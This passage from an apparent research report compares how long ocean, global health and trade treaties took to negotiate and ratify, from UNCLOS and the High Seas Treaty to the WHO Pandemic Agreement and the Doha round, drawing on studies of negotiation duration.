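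In December 1970 the General Assembly decided to hold a third conference, covering the law of the sea as a whole. The first had adopted conventions on the sea in 1958, and the second had failed in 1960 to settle how far from shore a country's territorial sea should reach. As Treves explains in *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea*, the number of independent states had doubled in the decade before Pardo's speech, and most of the new ones had not joined the 1958 conventions. They cared at least as much about the fish and minerals off their coasts as about shipping.

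The committee prepared for the conference from 1971 to 1973 but did not produce a basic draft, so the conference opened in December 1973 with a report in several volumes and no single text to amend. It held eleven sessions, several of them in two parts, and 160 states took part. By the time the text was adopted, the conference had met for about 92 weeks, roughly a fifth of the time since it opened.

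Delegates agreed to decide by consensus and to vote only after exhausting every effort to reach it. To make consensus possible, they treated the whole convention as a package deal, in which each state accepted articles it disliked in return for articles it wanted. Coastal states gained an exclusive economic zone of up to 200 nautical miles, where they control fishing and minerals. The naval and shipping powers kept the freedom to sail and fly through those zones and a right of passage through straits.

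A package deal lets states trade concessions across subjects, so it can produce agreement where separate talks would fail. It is also slow, because no delegation can safely accept one part until it has seen the rest. To keep settled points from being reopened, the chairs of the conference's main committees wrote negotiating texts on their own responsibility from 1975, and changed them only when an amendment had consensus behind it. Smaller groups did much of the bargaining and brought their results back to the full committees.

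### The dispute over seabed mining

By 1981 most of the draft had consensus support. The exception was Part XI, on the deep seabed, which created an International Seabed Authority to license mining companies and run one of its own, called the Enterprise. Private miners would have had to share technology with the Enterprise, and limits on production would have protected countries that mined the same metals on land. Industrial countries objected that they would supply much of the money and technology without enough control over the Authority.

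The United States hardened its position after Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981. The conference concluded that it could not reach consensus, and on 30 April 1982 it adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela voted against, and the Soviet Union, Britain and West Germany were among the countries that abstained.

The vote ended the conference without settling the dispute. The Convention opened for signature on 10 December 1982 and would enter into force 12 months after the 60th ratification, which did not come until November 1993. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (1994) counted 61 ratifications in July 1994, nearly all from developing countries. Those countries would soon be responsible for an Authority they could not easily pay for, and few of the states able to mine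 the seabed were members.

The entry lag of almost 12 years mainly delayed the Authority and the Convention's other new bodies. Governments could claim a 200-mile zone without waiting for the treaty, and the United States did so in 1983. Treves writes that the provisions not concerned with institutions are now presumed to match customary law, which binds states through their general practice. Governments that could enjoy most of the benefits without joining had less reason to hurry.

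In July 1990 the UN Secretary-General began informal consultations on Part XI of the Convention, which ran to 15 meetings over four years. The sixtieth ratification gave the negotiators a deadline, since the Convention would enter into force on 16 November 1994 whether or not they had finished. The General Assembly adopted their agreement on 28 July 1994 by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions, including Russia's, according to the United Nations' *Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994).

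The title describes the agreement as implementing Part XI, but it cancelled or replaced much of it. The text, in the Centre for International Law's *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS* (1994), made these main changes:

- The limits on production no longer apply, and ordinary trade rules govern seabed minerals instead.
- Miners have no general duty to hand over technology. The Enterprise has to buy it on the open market or get it through joint ventures.
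- Governments do not have to finance the Enterprise's mines.
- A Finance Committee that includes the largest contributors reviews the Authority's spending, and groups of states on its council can block decisions.

Most states applied these changes provisionally until the agreement entered into force in July 1996. Many industrial countries then joined, and by July 2008 the Convention had 154 member states as well as the European Community. The United States has still not joined. Its government sent the Convention to the Senate in 1994, but the Senate has never approved it.

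A forecaster could fairly give the Convention's negotiation time as 14 years or as 27, because the text that industrial states accepted did not exist until 1994. The UN General Assembly's *100ª sesión plenaria* (1994) records Australia's ambassador saying that it had taken 27 years and four sets of negotiations to reach a seabed regime.

### The Fish Stocks Agreement

The Fish Stocks Agreement covers fish that move between national zones and the high seas, the waters beyond those zones. States negotiated it in six sessions between April 1993 and August 1995. The subject was narrow, and they started from the Convention's general duty to cooperate on these fish.

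The agreement was much slower to become law. It entered into force in December 2001, six years after it opened for signature, even though it needed only 30 ratifications, half as many as the Convention. Part of the delay may be because several fishing nations disliked the rule that members may board and inspect one another's fishing boats on the high seas.

### The High Seas Treaty

The High Seas Treaty began with a working group that the General Assembly set up in November 2004 to look for gaps in the law. *An analysis of stagnation in multilateral law-making* (Kravik, 2021) describes the next decade as a dispute over whether the result should be binding. In 2011 the group settled on four subjects: genetic resources, protected areas, environmental impact assessments, and training and technology for poorer countries. The European Union and the main group of developing countries wanted a treaty.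 The United States, Japan, Canada, Iceland and Russia resisted, so the group recommended only a process that might lead to one.

In 2015 the United States, Japan and Russia still preferred to recommend "an international instrument", which could have meant a non-binding text. Supporters of a treaty held out, and the group recommended a binding instrument by consensus. The General Assembly agreed that June.

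A preparatory committee met in 2016 and 2017, and the conference opened in September 2018. The pandemic postponed the last of its four planned sessions by two years, from March 2020 to March 2022. The negotiators then needed a fifth session, and they finished the text when it was extended into March 2023. Without the postponement, the conference might have taken a little under three years, about as long as the Fish Stocks Agreement took. The ten years in the working group make up most of the time the treaty took.

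The treaty collected the 60 ratifications it needed in two years, while the Convention, which also needed 60, took almost 11. The treaty opened for signature on 20 September 2023. According to IISD's *With 60 Ratifications, BBNJ Agreement to Enter into Force in January 2026*, Palau was the first to ratify, in January 2024, and Sierra Leone and Morocco were the 60th and 61st, on 19 September 2025. The treaty entered into force 120 days later, on 17 January 2026, 2 years and 4 months after it opened for signature.

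One reason for the difference is that no large group of states was waiting for others to renegotiate the High Seas Treaty. Public occasions also helped. The United Nations' depositary record, *Law of the Sea*, shows that 18 states ratified the treaty on 9 June 2025, the first day of a UN ocean conference in Nice.

The treaty had 86 parties in March 2026, including China and Japan, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *Charting New Waters* (2026). The High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026) reports that it reached 100 on 23 September, after Germany, Canada and Australia ratified that week. Lebanon followed a day later. Nigeria ratified on 24 November, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria Submits BBJN Treaty Ratification Instrument to UN* (2026), bringing the total to at least 102. The United States has signed but not ratified, and Russia has not signed.

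The first conference of the parties meets in New York from 11 to 22 January 2027. The parties still have to agree on operating rules, institutions and how to share the benefits from genetic resources. South Africa signed in June 2025 but has not ratified, so it will probably be unable to vote at the opening, as Walters (2026) reports in *SA risks being benched as world decides who controls the high seas*.

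### Why ocean treaties kept coming

Kravik, a lawyer at the Norwegian foreign ministry, asked why states kept concluding treaties on the sea when, in his view, treaty-making had stalled in most other fields. He gives three reasons: states share a commitment to the basic rules, the balance of rights gives weaker states leverage, and the negotiations avoid old UN forums that can act only by consensus.

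In an article published in September 2021, after three sessions of the High Seas conference, he wrote that a binding treaty was all but certain. States adopted one 21 months later. His prediction was correct, but it only partly tests his explanation, because he had already used those talks as evidence for it.

The High Seas Treaty fits Kravik's point about shared rules fairly well. Its negotiators worked within the existing system, and the treaty does not replace the regional fisheries bodies or the Seabed Authority (National Law Review, 2026). Formal membership of the Convention mattered less than Kravik's argument might suggest, since Turkey joined the High Seas Treaty while declaring that it remained outside the Convention (Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's treaty database). But the shared rules themselves took 27 years to negotiate. States had no common position on seabed mining in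 1982, so shared rules can explain the treaties that came after 1994 but not the Convention itself.

Kravik's argument about leverage starts from the 200-mile zones, which gave small coastal and island states control over huge areas of sea. A treaty among those states can matter even if some large powers stay out. In 2015 the smaller states outlasted the United States, Japan and Russia, and Japan and Canada later joined the treaty they had resisted. Small states were also quick to ratify: the first eight parties were Palau, Chile, Belize, Seychelles, Monaco, Mauritius, Micronesia and Cuba. However, the High Seas Treaty covers the waters outside the zones, where generally only the country whose flag a ship flies has authority over it. Palau can therefore keep foreign fishing boats out of its own zone but not off the high seas. Weaker states' leverage over this treaty came more from how many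 of them there were than from the areas of sea they controlled.

The effect of voting rules is harder to judge. The High Seas conference could have adopted a text by a two-thirds vote, but it reached consensus, and Russia distanced itself from the result without blocking it. The possibility of a vote may have discouraged holding out, as Miettinen and Vanberg's model would predict. But the working group's decisive recommendation in 2015 also came by consensus. So did a 2009 agreement that lets ports turn away boats suspected of illegal fishing, which Kravik counts among the field's successes.

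Two ocean negotiations that have gone badly are better evidence for Kravik's view of consensus. He listed marine plastic among the new law of the sea initiatives, and the plastics talks are now deadlocked under a consensus rule. He also expected the Seabed Authority to adopt its Mining Code, the rules for commercial mining, within a few years. The Convention requires the Authority's council to approve such rules by consensus, and the council missed its 2025 target. Both negotiations had the Convention's shared rules and many coastal states with a strong interest in the outcome, which do not seem to be enough when any member can block the text.

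## How long have global health treaties taken?

Members of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, have negotiated three treaties that states join by ratifying, on tobacco, the illegal tobacco trade and pandemics. The pandemic treaty is not yet open for signature. WHO members also make law through the International Health Regulations, which bind every member that does not opt out in time.

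Each count in the table starts when governments decided to prepare the text. The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of all WHO members, made that decision in every case except the protocol, which the tobacco convention's members started themselves. The brackets show the negotiation time, then the time from adoption to entry into force.

| Text | How states join | Decision to prepare it | Adopted | Entry into force |
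|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Health Regulations, 2005 version | Opt-out | May 1995 | 23 May 2005 (10 years) | 15 June 2007 (2 years 1 month) |
| Framework Convention on Tobacco Control | Ratification | May 1996 | 21 May 2003 (7 years) | 27 February 2005 (1 year 9 months) |
| Protocol on illicit tobacco trade | Ratification | July 2007 | 12 November 2012 (5 years 4 months) | 25 September 2018 (5 years 10 months) |
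| Pandemic Agreement | Ratification | December 2021 | 20 May 2025 (3 years 6 months) | Not yet open for signature |
| 2024 amendments to the Regulations | Opt-out | May 2022 | 1 June 2024 (2 years) | 19 September 2025 (1 year 4 months) |

### The tobacco convention

The tobacco convention took seven years, longer than any of the nine environmental treaties, but formal talks filled less than two and a half of those years. The count could start earlier, with a May 1995 resolution on an international strategy for tobacco control, listed in the WHO FCTC secretariat's *WHA Resolutions*. That resolution led to a feasibility study, and in 1996 the Assembly chose a framework convention.

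The Assembly had never used its power to make treaties. Burci (2020), in *The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, explains that the Assembly borrowed the framework model from environmental law as a compromise, because states with large tobacco interests were unlikely to accept strict duties at once. The Assembly launched negotiations only in 1999 and 2000. By then Gro Harlem Brundtland had become head of WHO and made tobacco one of her main causes, and the World Bank had reported that tobacco control could raise government revenue. Some governments were still hesitant, so a working group first discussed what a convention might contain without negotiating it.

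The negotiating body held six sessions between October 2000 and February 2003. According to Burci, the first four produced a text with almost no agreed provisions. Many delegates were health officials who had no experience of treaty talks and refused to dilute measures they thought essential. Other delegations used this to propose weak alternatives. Firm regional positions, especially in Africa and the European Union, made trade-offs even harder. The chair then wrote a complete draft, which became the only basis for discussion at the fifth session. In the last two sessions, health officials made painful concessions, including giving up a total ban on tobacco advertising. The Assembly then adopted the convention by consensus.

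States ratified the *WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* quickly. According to the United Nations' record of the treaty, Norway signed and ratified it on the day it opened for signature, 16 June 2003. Armenia and Ghana brought the total to the required 40 on 29 November 2004, and the convention entered into force 90 days later. Most of its duties concern domestic measures, such as health warnings and smoke-free public places, which governments can fit to their own laws. It now has 183 parties. Six signatories have never ratified it: Argentina, Cuba, Haiti, Morocco, Switzerland and the United States.

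### Why the tobacco protocol took longer

Like the convention, the protocol on illicit trade needed 40 ratifications and had a 90-day wait, but it took more than three times as long to enter into force. Only members of the convention can join the protocol, so the countries eligible to join had already accepted its general aim. The difference must come mainly from what the protocol requires.

Delegates had expected smuggling to be an easy first subject for a protocol. The talks lasted almost four years, according to Burci, partly because it was hard to design a system for controlling the supply chain without involving tobacco companies. The protocol requires governments to track cigarettes from factory to sale, license manufacturers and create new criminal offences. To do this, a health ministry needs money for the tracking system and the support of customs, police, justice and finance officials.

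By December 2017, five years after its adoption, the global tobacco protocol had 34 ratifications. Ravelo (2017), in *Global tobacco protocol short of 6 countries to become international treaty*, reported obstacles including interference by tobacco companies and parliaments that did not understand the protocol's benefits. Some governments had finished the domestic process but sent their ratification documents to a WHO office instead of the UN treaty section, so their ratifications did not count.

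If the fortieth ratification of the protocol on illicit tobacco trade came by 2 July 2018, its members could hold their first meeting that October. Otherwise they would have to wait until 2020. Chad joined on 13 June and Brazil on 14 June, as Overheid.nl's *Protocol To Eliminate Illicit Trade In Tobacco Products* shows, and the fortieth ratification came on 27 June. The deadline probably brought forward some of the last ratifications, but it can't explain the earlier delay. Tobacco Asia's *Countries strengthen illicit trade fight* reports that Vanuatu became the 71st party, so well under half of the parent convention's members have joined.

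### The Pandemic Agreement

In March 2021 more than 20 heads of government called for a treaty on pandemics. The World Health Assembly met in a special session that November, days after South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19. On 1 December it set up a body to negotiate a new agreement and told it to finish by May 2024.

The negotiators missed that deadline because they disagreed about money, sharing vaccine technology, and how much each country should spend on preventing outbreaks. The hardest subject was access to pathogens. Drug companies need samples and genetic sequences of a new virus to make vaccines and tests. Many poorer countries, which had waited months for COVID-19 vaccines while richer countries bought up the early supply, wanted a guaranteed share of the resulting vaccines and tests in return for sharing pathogens quickly.

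The Assembly gave the negotiators up to another year. The United States left the talks in January 2025, when President Trump ordered its withdrawal from WHO. Delegates settled the main text that April. In committee, 124 countries voted for the agreement, none voted against it and 11 abstained. The Assembly adopted it the next day, 20 May 2025.

They reached agreement by postponing the details of the pathogen system. Under the outline in Article 12, participating manufacturers would make 20 per cent of their production of vaccines, medicines and tests available to WHO during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation. The agreement cannot open for signature until the Assembly has adopted an annex setting out how the system works. The NPT's drafters also postponed a hard subject, inspection, but states could sign and ratify the NPT in the meantime. In the pandemic negotiations,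 the countries that wanted benefits had reason to insist that the annex come first, because wealthy countries would have had less need to compromise on it once the rest of the agreement had taken effect.

### Where the annex stands in December 2026

A working group began negotiating the Pandemic Agreement annex in July 2025 and was due to finish by May 2026. It missed that deadline, and all WHO members supported an extension, according to Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’*.

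The main dispute is about when a company must accept its obligations. Developing countries want it to sign a binding contract before it receives a sample or sequence. Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHA79*, blame the missed deadline largely on developed countries' reluctance to accept this. They write for the Third World Network, a campaign group sympathetic to the developing countries' position. Cullinan (2026), in *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'*, reports EU negotiator Americo Zampetti's warning that polarisation over access could derail the agreement.

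*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two designs under discussion in July. Under the African countries' "federated model", countries or regions would hold samples and data, and a manufacturer would have to accept their access terms and sign a benefit contract with WHO. The European Union's "hybrid model" also has binding contracts and a WHO laboratory network, but differs on where to hold the material and when obligations begin.

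One objection to strict conditions is that manufacturers may get the sequences anyway. Pakistan's delegate answered in November that finding a sequence somewhere is different from timely, lawful and traceable access, and that countries will share more readily if they can see what they will get in return. Both points have merit. No contract can stop a company from using a sequence that scientists have already published, so the system will have to offer companies something better, such as early samples and legal certainty.

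The group's ninth meeting ended on 13 November 2026 without a finished annex. According to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), governments now aim to have it ready for the Assembly in May 2027. No state has signed or ratified the Pandemic Agreement, because neither step is possible yet. Four things must happen before it enters into force:

1. The working group agrees on the text of the annex.
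2. The Assembly adopts the annex.
3. The agreement opens for signature and ratification.
4. Sixty states or regional organisations ratify it. It enters into force 30 days after the sixtieth ratification.

The tobacco treaties give a rough idea of how long the last step could take. The tobacco convention received its sixtieth ratification in March 2005, 21 months after it opened for signature. At that pace, if the Pandemic Agreement opened in mid-2027, it would enter into force in the spring of 2029, more than seven years after the decision to negotiate. The illicit trade protocol had only 58 parties seven years after opening, and a similar pace would delay the Pandemic Agreement until 2034 or later. The Pandemic Agreement looks more like the protocol in that it requires money and work from several ministries, but many governments say they are eager to have it, and few said that about the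 protocol.

### Regulations that bind unless a state opts out

WHO's founding treaty lets the Assembly adopt regulations on certain health subjects, including quarantine. Governments accept this procedure when they join WHO. A new regulation then binds each member after a fixed period unless that member rejects it in time, whereas an ordinary treaty binds only governments that act to join it.

The 2005 International Health Regulations require states to report health emergencies that could spread across borders and to maintain the means of detecting them. WHO's head notified governments of the adopted text on 15 June 2005. They had 18 months to reject it or enter a reservation, and it took effect as scheduled 24 months after the notice, on 15 June 2007. The tobacco convention entered into force faster, 21 months after adoption, but with only 40 members, whereas the Regulations bound nearly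 all of WHO's members from the start.

In 2022 the Assembly shortened the periods for later amendments to 10 months for rejection and 12 months for entry into force. The 2024 amendments created a new, higher level of alert called a "pandemic emergency" and a mechanism to help poorer countries find funds. WHO sent notice of them on 19 September 2024, so under the new periods governments had until 19 July 2025 to reject them, and they took effect on 19 September 2025. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia had rejected the shorter periods, so the old ones applied to them until September 2026.

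The 2024 amendments therefore entered into force for most countries about 16 months after adoption, without countries having to ratify them. The United States rejected the amendments the day before the deadline, and Italy also rejected them.

An opt-out rule removes the wait for ratifications, but governments still have to negotiate a text that few will reject. Governments that need parliamentary approval also have to get it before the deadline, or reject the text and withdraw the rejection later. The Assembly can make regulations only on the subjects listed in WHO's founding treaty, such as quarantine and standards for medicines. The 2021 decision left the legal form of the pandemic agreement open, but in 2022 the negotiators chose an ordinary treaty as the basis for their work. The agreement's provisions on finance and technology would have been hard to fit into a quarantine regulation.

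### What COVID-19 did for the timetable

The pandemic killed more than seven million people by official counts, and it led to talks unusually quickly. The Assembly opened them less than two years after WHO declared an emergency, whereas the tobacco negotiators first met more than four years after the Assembly had chosen a convention. But the pandemic talks then took about as long as the median for the nine environmental treaties.

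One reason is that the disaster also made the main dispute harder to settle. It gave poorer countries a recent and painful reason to hold out for a share of vaccines, and it showed wealthy countries how much they might have to give up in the next pandemic if they promised one. The Chernobyl accident conventions did not require governments to give up anything comparable. The pressure also faded, since WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency over in May 2023, a year before the first deadline. According to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), by September 2026 a few delegations described the issues as so basic that there was no reason to rush, although WHO's leaders were still telling them that another pandemic was inevitable.

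Governments revised the Regulations faster after outbreaks. The Assembly ordered a revision in 1995, but governments did not start negotiating a final text until after SARS, a new respiratory disease, killed almost 800 people in 2002 and 2003. They finished in May 2005. After COVID-19, governments again agreed on changes to the Regulations, a year before they adopted the Pandemic Agreement, even though the two sets of talks overlapped and often involved the same officials. Both times they were amending existing rules, and in 2024 they could leave the dispute over pathogens to the Pandemic Agreement talks.

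## How long have trade negotiations taken?

Governments have finished eight rounds of world trade talks, the shortest in four months and the longest in about seven and a half years. A ninth round opened in Doha in November 2001 and is still unfinished. The first eight took place under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty on import duties and other trade rules. The eighth round created the World Trade Organization (WTO), which took over in 1995 and now has 166 members.

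The dates and participants in the table come from Moser and Rose. The subjects of the finished rounds come from the WTO's *The GATT years*.

| Round | Began | Ended | Participants | Length | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva | April 1947 | October 1947 | 23 | 6 months | Tariffs |
| Annecy | April 1949 | August 1949 | 13 | 4 months | Tariffs |
| Torquay | September 1950 | April 1951 | 38 | 7 months | Tariffs |
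| Geneva II | January 1955 | May 1956 | 26 | 16 months | Tariffs |
| Dillon | September 1960 | July 1962 | 26 | 22 months | Tariffs |
| Kennedy | May 1964 | June 1967 | 62 | 37 months | Tariffs, anti-dumping duties |
| Tokyo | September 1973 | November 1979 | 102 | 74 months | Tariffs, other trade barriers |
| Uruguay | September 1986 | April 1994 | 123 | 91 months | The above, plus services, patents and copyright, farming, textiles, settling disputes |
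| Doha | November 2001 | Unfinished | 153 in 2012 | 301 months by December 2026 | Farming, industrial tariffs, services, fishing subsidies and others |

The eight finished rounds lasted a median of 19 months and a mean of 32. Including Doha at its present length raises the median to only 22 months but the mean to 62.

The first round took longer, 22 months, if counted from December 1945, when, according to the WTO, 15 countries began talks on cutting tariffs. Twenty-three countries signed the result in October 1947. The tariff cuts took effect by June 1948, because the members applied GATT provisionally. They expected a larger International Trade Organization to follow, but the US Congress opposed its charter and the organisation was never created. GATT remained provisional for 47 years.

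### Why the rounds grew longer

Moser and Rose note that the rounds have lengthened as the number of participants has grown, but the early rounds don't fit this pattern well. The Torquay round had 38 participants and took seven months, while the Dillon round had 26 and took 22 months. Both dealt only with tariffs, so a longer list of subjects cannot explain the difference either. The Dillon round took longer partly because the new European Economic Community was replacing its members' separate tariffs with a common one, and other countries wanted compensation before they discussed new cuts.

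From the 1960s, both the agenda and the membership grew. The Tokyo round was the first major attempt to deal with barriers other than tariffs, such as subsidies, product standards and rules on government purchasing. These are harder to negotiate than tariffs because governments can exchange one numerical tariff cut for another, but a rule on subsidies requires an agreed definition of a subsidy and often a change in domestic law. The Uruguay round added new fields, including services and intellectual property. It had only a fifth more participants than the Tokyo round but a much longer agenda, and it took 17 months longer. Eight rounds are too few to separate the effect of a longer agenda from that of a larger membership.

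A long agenda can also help, because it allows package deals like the one in the law of the sea talks. The WTO credits the package approach with making farm reform possible in the Uruguay round, but calls the record since then inconclusive. Members failed to agree in two years of separate talks on shipping, but in 1997 they succeeded in separate talks on telecommunications, information technology equipment and financial services.

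The rounds also differed in whether every member had to accept every part. Most of the Tokyo round's agreements on trade barriers other than tariffs bound only the countries that chose to join them, mainly a few industrial ones. The Uruguay round made several of these agreements binding on all WTO members. The Doha round combined more obstacles, with more participants than any earlier round, a wide agenda, decisions by consensus, and a rule that nothing was final until members had agreed on nearly everything.

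### What 88 regional agreements show

Because there have been so few rounds of world trade talks, Moser and Rose studied 88 regional trade agreements signed between 1988 and 2009. Such agreements cover a limited group of countries, which need not be neighbours. Moser and Rose used news reports to measure the time from the announcement that talks would begin to the announcement of a deal, which often came weeks or months before signature. The average was 28 months.

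They analysed the durations with a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard method for studying how long things last:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h(t) is the hazard, the chance that talks still open at time t will conclude in the next short period. The baseline, h₀(t), is the same for all talks and can rise or fall over time in any way. Each x is a feature of the talks, such as the number of parties, and each β measures how strongly that feature is linked to the hazard. The model assumes a feature multiplies the hazard by the same amount throughout the talks.

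Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives the multiplier for the rate at which talks conclude. The coefficient for talks that span more than one region is −0.687, and e^−0.687 is 0.50, so these talks conclude at half the rate of otherwise similar talks within one region. Moser and Rose used the logarithm of the number of parties, which has a coefficient of −0.642, so doubling the number of parties multiplies the rate by 2^−0.642, or 0.64.

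| Difference between two sets of talks | Coefficient | Effect on the rate of conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many parties | −0.642 | 36 per cent lower |
| Parties from more than one region | −0.687 | 50 per cent lower |
| Twice as much trade relative to the size of the economy | 0.585 | 50 per cent higher |
| Twice the income per person | 0.245 | 19 per cent higher |

By the time half of all two-party talks have produced a deal, the model implies that about 36 per cent of otherwise similar four-party talks would have done so, or 20 per cent if the four parties came from different regions. If the rate of reaching a deal stayed constant over time, a 36 per cent lower rate would make four-party talks last about 56 per cent longer on average than two-party talks, not 36 per cent longer.

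The estimates are fairly uncertain. The standard errors imply a reduction of between 24 and 46 per cent when the number of parties doubles, and between 23 and 67 per cent when the parties span regions. Population, income differences between the partners and their existing trade with each other had no measurable effect.

All 88 agreements were signed, so the study leaves out talks that collapsed or were still open. For example, 34 countries negotiated the proposed Free Trade Area of the Americas before the talks broke down in 2005. If talks among many countries fail more often, the disadvantage of having many countries is larger than the study estimates. Moser and Rose also dropped agreements whose starting dates they could not find, and these were probably not a random sample. In *Cheap talk*, Baccini (2014) found that about 90 per cent of the missing dates in his own search belonged to poor,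 small countries.

Baccini avoided both problems by limiting his study to two-party trade negotiations between developing countries and six rich partners, including the United States, the European Union and Japan, from 1990 to 2007. He covered all 84 of these negotiations, 70 of which had led to a signed agreement. Talks were shorter when both sides had less corruption and stronger legal systems. Chile and the United States, for example, agreed a 989-page text in three years. Corruption and the strength of legal systems predicted speed better than how democratic the countries were. Baccini's explanation is that negotiators can more easily learn what a transparent government wants.

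Moser and Rose concluded that their results were discouraging for the Doha round. Taken literally, their coefficient implies that talks among 153 countries conclude at about 6 per cent of the rate of two-party talks. But this extrapolates the model far beyond the size of most regional agreements, and the Uruguay round, with 123 participants, took only about three times as long as the average regional agreement.

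### Ambitious agreements and domestic politics

*On the Path to Trade Liberalisation* (Mölders 2016) measures negotiation and ratification times separately for 107 trade agreements. The time from the start of talks to entry into force ranged from just under a year for the Pan-Arab Free Trade Area to more than ten years for Panama and Chile. Agreements between two countries were quicker to negotiate than those with more members. Agreements with more commitments beyond tariffs took longer to negotiate and to ratify, but Mölders found some evidence that spending more time on negotiation led to quicker ratification.

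According to Mölders, negotiations took longer for less democratic countries and for countries where more institutions could block the government's decisions. Democracies usually have more of these institutions, so the two effects partly cancel out.

Lechner and Wüthrich studied how new commitments affect the length of trade talks. The 198 negotiations since 1990 in their data took a median of 645 days (about 21 months) from opening to signature, and a mean of two and a half years. India and Sri Lanka took 26 days in 1998. Australia and South Korea took almost 14 years, although they held their first formal round only in 2009, five years before they signed.

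The study measured ambition by checking each agreement for 152 features in seven areas, including services, investment and product standards, and comparing them with everything each country had accepted in earlier agreements. If a new agreement went beyond a country's earlier commitments on 20% of features, averaged across the seven areas, its score for that country was 0.2.

In the version of the study published in 2018, raising the score by 0.1 added an average of 279 days to talks among democracies but made no significant difference among less democratic countries. Services, investment and intellectual property caused the longest delays. Lechner and Wüthrich argue that voters cannot tell how unfamiliar commitments will affect them, so elected governments hold out for exceptions. In 12-country talks on a Pacific trade agreement, for instance, Australia resisted American demands for longer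 protection of drug companies' test data because it feared that medicines would cost more.

This study's results changed between versions, so they call for some caution. In the 2016 draft, a gap between countries' starting positions did not lengthen their talks, but in the published version it lengthened them modestly. In the draft, democracies also generally negotiated faster, until an agreement required new commitments on about 19 per cent of features.

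The link between ambition and delay is more convincing, because Mölders also found it using a different measure. But ambition may not cause the delay. Lechner and Wüthrich scored the ambition of the finished text, and negotiators who take longer may have time to add more to it.

### The narrower WTO agreements

Since 1995, WTO members have adopted three notable texts that needed ratification by two-thirds of the membership. Work on each began as part of the Doha programme or soon became part of it. The brackets show the time from the start of that work to adoption, then from adoption to entry into force.

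| Text | Work began | Adopted | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment on access to medicines | November 2001 | 6 December 2005 (4 years 1 month) | 23 January 2017 (11 years 2 months) |
| Trade Facilitation Agreement | August 2004 | 7 December 2013 (9 years 4 months) | 22 February 2017 (3 years 2 months) |
| Fisheries Subsidies Agreement | November 2001 | 17 June 2022 (20 years 7 months) | 15 September 2025 (3 years 3 months) |

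The Trade Facilitation Agreement has a narrow subject, simplifying customs procedures, which benefits nearly everybody. It still took longer to negotiate than the whole Uruguay Round, because WTO members had tied it to the rest of the Doha agenda and every member could block the result. Even after members adopted the agreement, India refused in July 2014 to let it go forward for ratification until they settled its concerns about public food stocks, which took until November.

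The Trade Facilitation Agreement's design helped with ratification by letting developing countries decide when to carry out each measure and delay some until they received help. By December 2026, 162 of the 166 members had ratified it, according to the WTO's *Members finish review of Trade Facilitation Agreement, agree steps to boost implementation* (2026).

The Fisheries Subsidies Agreement bans government support for illegal fishing and for fishing of overfished stocks. It entered into force after 111 ratifications (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2025), almost twice the 60 that the High Seas Treaty needed. Members finished the text by postponing the hardest question, how to limit subsidies that help countries build fleets too large for the available fish. If they do not agree on wider rules within four years of entry into force, the agreement ends unless they decide otherwise.

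The amendment on medicines makes it easier for poor countries to import cheap copies of patented drugs. It was the quickest of the three to negotiate but by far the slowest to take effect, because a temporary waiver agreed in 2003 already allowed such imports and governments gained little by ratifying. Both versions of the rules are now in use. Trade β Blog's *Is it time for WTO members to rethink how ratifications work?* (2023) gives the example of Côte d'Ivoire, which applies the amended text, and neighbouring Ghana, which applies the original. None of the three texts has been ratified by every member, although all members joined the consensus on them.

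### Where the talks stand in December 2026

WTO members have never formally closed the Doha round. At their 2015 conference in Nairobi, they recorded that they disagreed about whether to keep its mandate. A forecaster could therefore treat the round as a censored case, still unfinished after 25 years, or as a failure with no official end date.

The committee set up to run the Doha talks still meets. On 30 November 2026 the WTO's head, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, told it that no subject had returned to substantive negotiations, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026). The chair of the talks on wider fisheries rules was more hopeful and wants members to start work on a text early in 2027. Trade ministers are next due to meet in 2028. Their last conference, in Yaoundé in March 2026, ended without agreement even on extending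 a ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions, as Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026) reports.

Groups of willing WTO members have got further. More than 120 members support an agreement to make foreign investment easier. Its text was finished in July 2023, less than three years after formal talks began. Another group, which now has 67 participants, opened talks on electronic commerce in January 2019 and finished a text in July 2024.

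However, adding such an agreement to the WTO's rules requires the consent of every member, including those that do not plan to join the agreement. India has blocked the investment agreement, arguing that it threatens the organisation's basic principles. Unlike the landmine campaigners, who could finish a treaty without the countries that opposed it, supporters of a WTO agreement can proceed without their opponents only by working outside the WTO's rules or by writing the results into their own national commitments, as members did with telecommunications in 1997.

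In March 2026 the e-commerce group chose to apply its agreement outside WTO rules for the time being, with the WTO's head as depositary. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that the four countries questioned this arrangement in July. The United States said the agreement was not a WTO agreement. Participants still need approval at home, and Switzerland's public consultation runs until 28 January 2027 (Ziegler, *WTO*, 2026).

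India may be softening its position. In September it circulated principles for safeguards under which members could accept agreements of this kind. According to Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026), experts disagree about whether India intends to lift its block or only to look more conciliatory. The principles are part of wider talks on WTO reform, which also need consensus.

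## What determines how fast treaties are ratified?

Governments ratify a treaty faster when fewer domestic institutions can block it and when neighbouring countries have already joined. How soon the treaty then enters into force depends on how many ratifications it needs, and even more on whether particular states must ratify it.

### How researchers measure ratification speed

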